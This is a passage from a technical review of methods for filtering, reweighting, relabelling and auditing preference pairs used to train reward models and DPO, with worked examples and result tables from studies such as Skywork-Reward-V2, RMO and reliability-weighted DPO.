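The method then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements. With $g$ as the gap, each pair's training loss is multiplied by

$$W = \min\big(e^{g/\beta},\, 1\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. When $\beta$ is 1, a pair with a gap of −1 has a weight of 0.37 and one with a gap of −3 has a weight of 0.05, so the reward model learns mainly from mild disagreements.

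The table shows the average accuracy over the seven countries. The middle column covers only the test pairs that the original OpenAssistant model ordered differently from the country's annotators, so that model scores zero in this column by definition.

| Training on the country's pairs | OpenAssistant, all test pairs | OpenAssistant, disagreements only | Tülu 3, all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
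| None | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtered pairs, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Filtered pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |

Training only on the filtered pairs, without weights, reduced accuracy on all test pairs to below 50% for both models. The fall was 15 points for OpenAssistant and 24 for Tülu 3, though the paper calls this result slightly worse than training on all the pairs. For OpenAssistant, the two columns imply that the trained model was correct on only about a third of the pairs the original model had got right. It contradicted the original model on about 64% of all pairs, about as often where the country's annotators agreed with that model as where they did not.

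With weights, the filter slightly beat training on all OpenAssistant pairs while using about half the data, and it raised accuracy on the disagreements from 27% to 41%. The choice of pairs also mattered: at $\tau = 0.7$, which kept 58% of the data, the method reached 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random subset of the same size with the same weights. However, 0.7 was the best of nine values on this same evaluation, so the advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

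For Tülu 3, the more capable starting model, the filter reduced accuracy slightly, and weighting all the pairs gained almost nothing over ordinary training. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model may overfit when few pairs remain. The evidence for reversing the filter therefore comes mostly from the weaker of the two models.

The weights also reflect a judgement about what a minority's reward model should learn. Oh and colleagues regard very high accuracy on the disagreements as a possible sign of bias, and want each country's model to keep what they call core global values. But if most people in a country firmly reject an answer that the general-purpose model scores highly, their labels get the least weight on the question where they differ most from everyone else.

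### When the disagreement is an error

*WorldPM* (2025) makes a strong case against filtering with reward models. The paper sorted preference pairs from online forums by the difference in their scores under a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, then compared the pairs a filter would keep with those it would discard. The discarded pairs were about as informative as the kept ones once the results were reversed. The paper concludes that the discarded pairs reflect real preferences that point the other way, so later models trained on the filtered data mainly learn the first reward model's criteria.

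The second half of that conclusion is more convincing than the first. The filter discarded only pairs whose labels contradict the reward model, so a model trained on those pairs will learn roughly the opposite of the reward model's preferences, whether the labels came from a minority with different tastes, careless annotators or coin flips. The reversed results therefore don't show whether the labels reflect real preferences or mistakes.

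Some of the disagreements in PRISM look like mistakes. In one of the most extreme examples that Oh and colleagues list, a reply about how many slices a cheesecake yields continues into a fragment of program code. They give annotator error as one possible cause of strong disagreements and as one of their reasons for reducing the weights.

The reward model can also be wrong. A Canadian user asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. The annotator preferred an encouraging reply, but the reward model scored another reply 6.25 points higher, even though it began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The filter keeps this pair as a distinctively Canadian preference, but people in most countries would probably make the same choice. The weighting then reduces the pair's influence to about 0.2% of an ordinary pair's, so a correct label has almost no effect.

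Human checks suggest that errors are common among the labels that reward models contradict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a pair when two reward models support its label and flips the label when they disagree with it. For comparison, people reviewed the decisions of two older reward models. They agreed with 72% of the labels the Gemma-based model kept and 61% of its flips. For the Llama-based model, the figures were 69% and 57%. Keeping every original label would therefore have preserved many that the reviewers thought wrong.

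The same figures mean that around four in ten flips went against the reviewers' judgement. Some of those pairs may have been near-ties, and others may have been legitimate preferences that the filter reversed. The review can't show how many of the reversed preferences came from a minority unless the reviewers included members of it, because a reviewer who shares the majority's taste will agree with reward-model flips that reflect that taste.

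## What can replace a single cutoff, and how can a filter be checked?

A single cutoff applies the same rule to every low score, whatever its cause. Developers can instead set a separate cutoff for each category, give doubtful pairs less weight, change how training uses the score gaps, or pay people to relabel some of the pairs. These methods all take more resources than a single cutoff, and any of them can go wrong without lowering the average score.

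### Quotas by category

To apply a quota, a developer labels every example with a category such as its task, language or source, ranks the examples within each category, and keeps a set share of each. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 creative-writing examples and 1,000 information-seeking ones, and the top half of the whole dataset contains 800 creative examples and 200 information-seeking ones. Keeping the top half of each category instead retains 500 of each, which replaces 300 creative examples with 300 lower-scoring information-seeking ones.

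How much this lowers the average quality of the kept examples depends on why the scores differ. If both categories have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a split of 800 to 200 means their average scores are 1.68 apart. The table gives the average quality of the kept examples, in standard deviations above the average of all 2,000, assuming that scores measure quality perfectly within each category.

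| Reason for the difference in scores | Top half of the whole dataset | Top half of each category |
|---|---|---|
| Creative examples really are better | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| The reward model scores creative writing 1.68 too high | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Using the quota loses about a quarter of a standard deviation if the difference is real and gains about as much if it is not. The scores can't show which is true, so someone has to read the 300 examples the quota would bring in.

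Quotas are the wrong choice when a category really is bad. If one source consists mostly of truncated web pages, a 50% quota still keeps half of that source. Equal quotas are also wrong for a category that is already oversupplied, which is why UltraMix set a much higher cutoff for its code dataset. If the reward model can't rank examples within a category, a quota keeps a set share of them but not necessarily the useful ones.

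In a small category, a developer would do better to keep every pair or look for more, as the UltraMix team did for its depleted tasks. Role playing, for example, makes up 0.37% of the 40 million preference pairs collected for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs with the same mix would contain 37 role-playing pairs.

Most of the work is labelling the categories, which a language model can do fairly reliably. People who checked 500 of the task labels in the Skywork collection accepted 96.2% of them. There is little direct evidence that quotas produce better models. The nearest comparison is ReST, where separate cutoffs for each sentence did about as well as a single one.

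### Weighting pairs instead of dropping them

A cutoff gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0, while weighting also allows values in between. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the ten-model study of HH-RLHF, presents an early version of weighting. Its final method combines soft labels and adaptive margins in one rule. The rule gives each pair its own soft label, $t = \sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average gap across the ten reward models, rather than assuming one error rate for all labels. A new reward model then trains towards these soft labels.

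In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives detailed advice. The average gap is −5.86, so $t$ is 0.003 and the new model learns almost the opposite of the recorded label. For a pair with an average gap of 0, $t$ is 0.5 and training pulls the two scores together.

Every pair stays in the dataset, but the human labels now affect the new model only through the ensemble. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair after the ten models had been trained would flip the sign of both $\hat\mu$ and the new model's gap, leaving the loss unchanged. The new model therefore learns to reproduce the ensemble's estimate for each pair, including its mistakes on hard ones.

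Wang and colleagues used the new reward model to train Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning. GPT-4-turbo compared its answers with those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model, on 100 prompts per test. Llama-2-7B trained with the new reward model won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmlessness. On helpfulness it won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Flipping the most suspect labels did nearly as well, with 66 wins and 10 losses on harmlessness and 55.2 points on Arena-Hard, against 55.3 for the weighted method. The main comparisons did not test dropping the suspect pairs, so they don't show that weighting is better than filtering. The weighted method also requires ten extra reward models.

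Later methods disagree about which pairs deserve more weight. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) amplifies pairs whose absolute gap under a reward model is below a threshold and dampens those above it. *GFRIEND* (2025) does the reverse. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the preference levels of the chosen and rejected responses, its weight is

$$w = \log\big(1 + e^{\alpha |g^+ - g^-|}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a tied pair gets a weight of 0.69 and a pair three levels apart gets 3.05. The dispute over hard pairs applies to both methods, but in a milder form because neither discards any pairs. Both use absolute differences, so they treat a strong preference against the label the same as a strong preference for it.

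Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a different team from the one that compared ten reward models, do without a separate reward model. They first train the language model with ordinary DPO, then give each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the loss uses this probability instead:

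$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A reliability $w$ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence and 0 reverses its label. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Training and reweighting then alternate. The table applies the paper's formulas and its language-model settings to four pairs, assuming the implicit gaps have a spread of 1. Influence is the factor that multiplies each pair's gradient.

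| Implicit gap | Reliability after the first pass | Influence in ordinary DPO | Influence after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| −2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| −3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The pair at −3 has almost no influence left, even though a reliability of 0.60 sounds like a mild correction. In practice the method works much like a filter with a gradual cutoff.

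To test it, the team flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. The last column shows PLC-DPO, the method by Cho and colleagues that sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Reliability weights | PLC-DPO |
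|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Both methods performed well with flipped labels, more likely because they stop the model from fitting any contradictory pair too strongly than because they identified the wrong labels. The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the flagged pairs were flipped. PLC-DPO did no better than chance at targeting flipped pairs. When 20% of labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction fell on those pairs. Yet it performed as well as the reliability weights, and both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped.

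Weighting pairs by reliability may also be little better than discarding the suspect ones. Luo and colleagues compared the two in a simulation with a linear model and randomly flipped labels. The relative error was 0.632 for ordinary DPO, 0.410 after discarding the most suspicious pairs and 0.381 with reliability weights, so discarding achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that weighting did. The language-model experiment did not include this comparison.

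### Reshaping the gaps during training

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, remove only a few pairs and change how the model trains on the rest. RMO is short for Reward Margin Optimization, and a reward margin is the same thing as a gap. Here it is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two whole responses. The method has three steps:

1. Train a proxy model on all the data. Remove the pairs whose gap was negative before training and fell further, and randomly thin out those whose gap is still small.
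2. Give every training batch a wide range of gaps. The algorithm sorts the pairs by gap, deals them out to the batches in turn, and then swaps pairs between batches whenever this increases the total variance within batches.
3. Add a term to the DPO loss that is larger for pairs whose gap is below the median, so that training pushes those gaps up.

For example, the second step would deal gaps of −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into two batches, one with −4, −2, 1 and 3 and the other with −3, −1, 2 and 4. Each batch then has two pairs that the model already orders correctly and two that it doesn't.

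The formula printed for the first step keeps pairs with small gaps and removes those with large ones, which contradicts the text. The text is probably right, because the paper reports removing 6% of the data. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 140, so the printed formula, with its threshold of 14, would remove most of the data.

The experiments used about 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o compared each trained model with the model it started from, and the table gives length-corrected win rates.

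| Model | DPO, random batches | First step only | Second step only | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 62.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 61.3% |

The full method gained 5.6 points on average, although the paper's text gives 3.4. Rearranging the batches, which discards no data, gained 3.1 points, about as much as the filter's 2.8. Adding the filter to the rearranged batches gained only another 0.9 points. For the smallest Llama model, results got worse once the filter removed more than about 10% of the pairs.

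The explanation for the batch effect is less secure than the effect itself. Random batches already contain most of the dataset's variance, so rearranging them raised the variance within batches by only 7–8%. When Ru and colleagues instead reduced that variance by about 97%, the models lost only 1.5 points on average compared with random batches. It is odd that the small increase had twice the effect of the large reduction. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.75 points, and repeated runs would help show how much of this difference is noise. The models are also small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the method needs an extra training run for the proxy.

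### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Weighting cannot add information to a single label. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even a rule given the true gap would misjudge 40% of labels when that gap is 0.4. For hard pairs, developers need more evidence, and the most direct source is another human judgement.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest published attempt to combine human and AI curation. Its first stage ran eight rounds on just under a million pairs:

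1. People label a "gold" set, using search engines and language models to check facts and code but making the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trains on a "silver" set labelled by language models, and the team tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model orders wrongly, the system retrieves eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. It retrieves fewer for pairs ordered correctly, for example four if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6.
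4. Language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the next round begins.

People therefore work mainly on the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong. The second stage applies the results to the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It uses two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified pairs. A label stays if both models support it, and language models can resolve some disagreements. After filtering, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

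An earlier version of the project, with 16 million pairs, shows what the human labels contributed. The table gives average reward-model scores on benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Curation | Doubtful pairs dropped | Some also kept with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| With human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Language models and reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

The score was 72.2 without curation. Flipping labels added 4 points when people had guided the decisions and almost nothing when they had not, which fits the earlier evidence.

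However, human labels help more when annotators have guidance and tools. In a test of the first round, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding a description of what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search and other tools, increased it to 3.2.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. This implies roughly 100,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $80,000, excluding the cost of running the language models. The labels amount to well under 1% of the pairs.

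The procedure is less suited to disputed preferences. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They also followed written guidelines for each pair, and the paper acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences. To keep those preferences, a developer needs annotators from the group concerned, and perhaps a separate reward model, as in the reversed cultural filter.

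### Auditing a filter

An audit should start with retention rates by task, language and source. Developers need to label these categories before filtering and record which rule removed each example. The Skywork team reports that over 95% of its pairs are in English and about 2.5% in Chinese, but a breakdown of the whole collection doesn't show how much of each language the filter kept. Rates for small categories are uncertain. If a filter keeps 50 of 100 Spanish examples, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A low rate justifies a closer look but doesn't prove the filter is at fault, because the category may contain more bad examples.

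Next, people should read a random sample of the discarded pairs, mixed with some kept pairs so that they can't tell which the filter removed. They should record whether each pair is a tie, a hard but correct pair, a wrong label, a difference of taste or a poor prompt. If 60 of 200 discarded pairs are correct and useful, the share among all discarded pairs is probably between 24% and 36%.

A sample of that size can easily miss rare cases. Even if it contains no refusals of dangerous requests, such refusals could still make up 1.5% of the discarded data, or 1,500 of every 100,000 examples. Safety-critical categories therefore need their own samples.

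Scoring the same data with a second reward model can show which filtering decisions depend on the first. Suppose each model keeps 500 of 1,000 examples. Two unrelated models would have about 250 in common by chance, so an overlap of 400 is substantial, while 270 would mean that the selection depends almost entirely on the choice of model. Chance overlap grows with the retention rate. If two unrelated models each keep 80% of the data, each will keep about 80% of the examples the other keeps. The examples that only one model discards are the most useful to read.

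High overlap does not prove that a filter is right, because reward models are often closely related. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that 16 of the 20 top models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. When the team combined two older Skywork models, reviewers agreed with 71% of the labels kept and 60% of those flipped, no better than with the stronger model alone. Combining the project's two new models, one trained only on human-verified pairs, raised these figures to 86% and 92%.

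To check a filter, developers should compare models trained on the filtered set, the full set and a random subset the same size as the filtered set. The random subset is needed because using less data can itself change the result. In Qi and colleagues' DPO test on the Skywork dataset, training on the selected tenth of the data scored 2.5 points higher than training on the full set, but training on a random tenth also scored 1.5 points higher. A second random subset, with the same mix of tasks as the filtered set, would show whether any remaining gain comes from the choice of examples or only from the mix.

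Each version needs several training runs. In the reliability-weight experiment, the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 2.9 points, larger than many of the gains that filtering studies report. The results also need breaking down by task, with separate tests of refusals and of any category from which the filter removed many examples.

### Why the judge must be independent

None of these training comparisons is reliable if the judge has the same biases as the filter. Suppose half the responses in a dataset use bulleted lists, which make them no better or worse. A reward model that scores lists higher filters the data, and the model trained on the filtered data uses lists in 80% of its answers instead of 50%. If the judge prefers a list 70% of the time when the other answer has none, this model wins 56% of comparisons against one trained on all the data, although its answers are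 no better. It would also beat a model trained on a random subset by the same margin, so that control can't reveal the bias.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related bias in language models that act as judges. A judge favours models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from, or from another model in the same family. Many studies of preference filtering have some connection of this kind.

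| Study | What selects or corrects the data | What judges the result | How far this weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, on WildChat | ArmoRM | ArmoRM for choosing cutoffs, other judges for the final tests | A lot for the cutoffs, less for the final gains |
| Yeh and Li | Six reward models or GPT-4o | Other reward models and GPT-4o | Considerably for the ranking of methods |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on held-out pairs, mostly labelled by GPT-4 | GPT-4, and ArmoRM in one test | Moderately; the gains may reflect GPT-4's taste |
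| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models trained on human labels | GPT-4, which also checked the gaps | Moderately; human raters largely agreed with GPT-4 |
| Luo and colleagues | The trained model's own gaps | A Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Little for detecting flips, more for win rates |
| Ru and colleagues | The gaps of the base and proxy models | GPT-4o | Slightly, though every result depends on one judge |
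| Djuhera and colleagues | FsfairX and Llama 3.3 70B | Benchmarks, many with answers a program can check | Little |

In Yeh and Li's study, cleaning by a committee of reward models beat cleaning by GPT-4o, but another reward model gave the scores, so a shared bias could explain the result. Such a bias can't easily explain why removing suspect pairs beat flipping them. Flipping makes the labels agree with the committee, so a judge with the committee's biases should have favoured flipping.

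The best way to check a filter is with a test that uses no preference model, such as mathematics with known answers, code that must run, or instructions that a program can check. Scores on these tests can fall even when a judge model's ratings improve. For example, Selective DPO more than doubled Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but halved its score on GSM8K.

For open-ended answers, the most independent judges are people who had no part in labelling the data and don't know which model wrote which answer. In the example with bulleted lists, 400 comparisons by these judges would measure the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If they had no preference for lists, the win rate would probably be close to 50%, which would cast doubt on the automatic judge's 56%.
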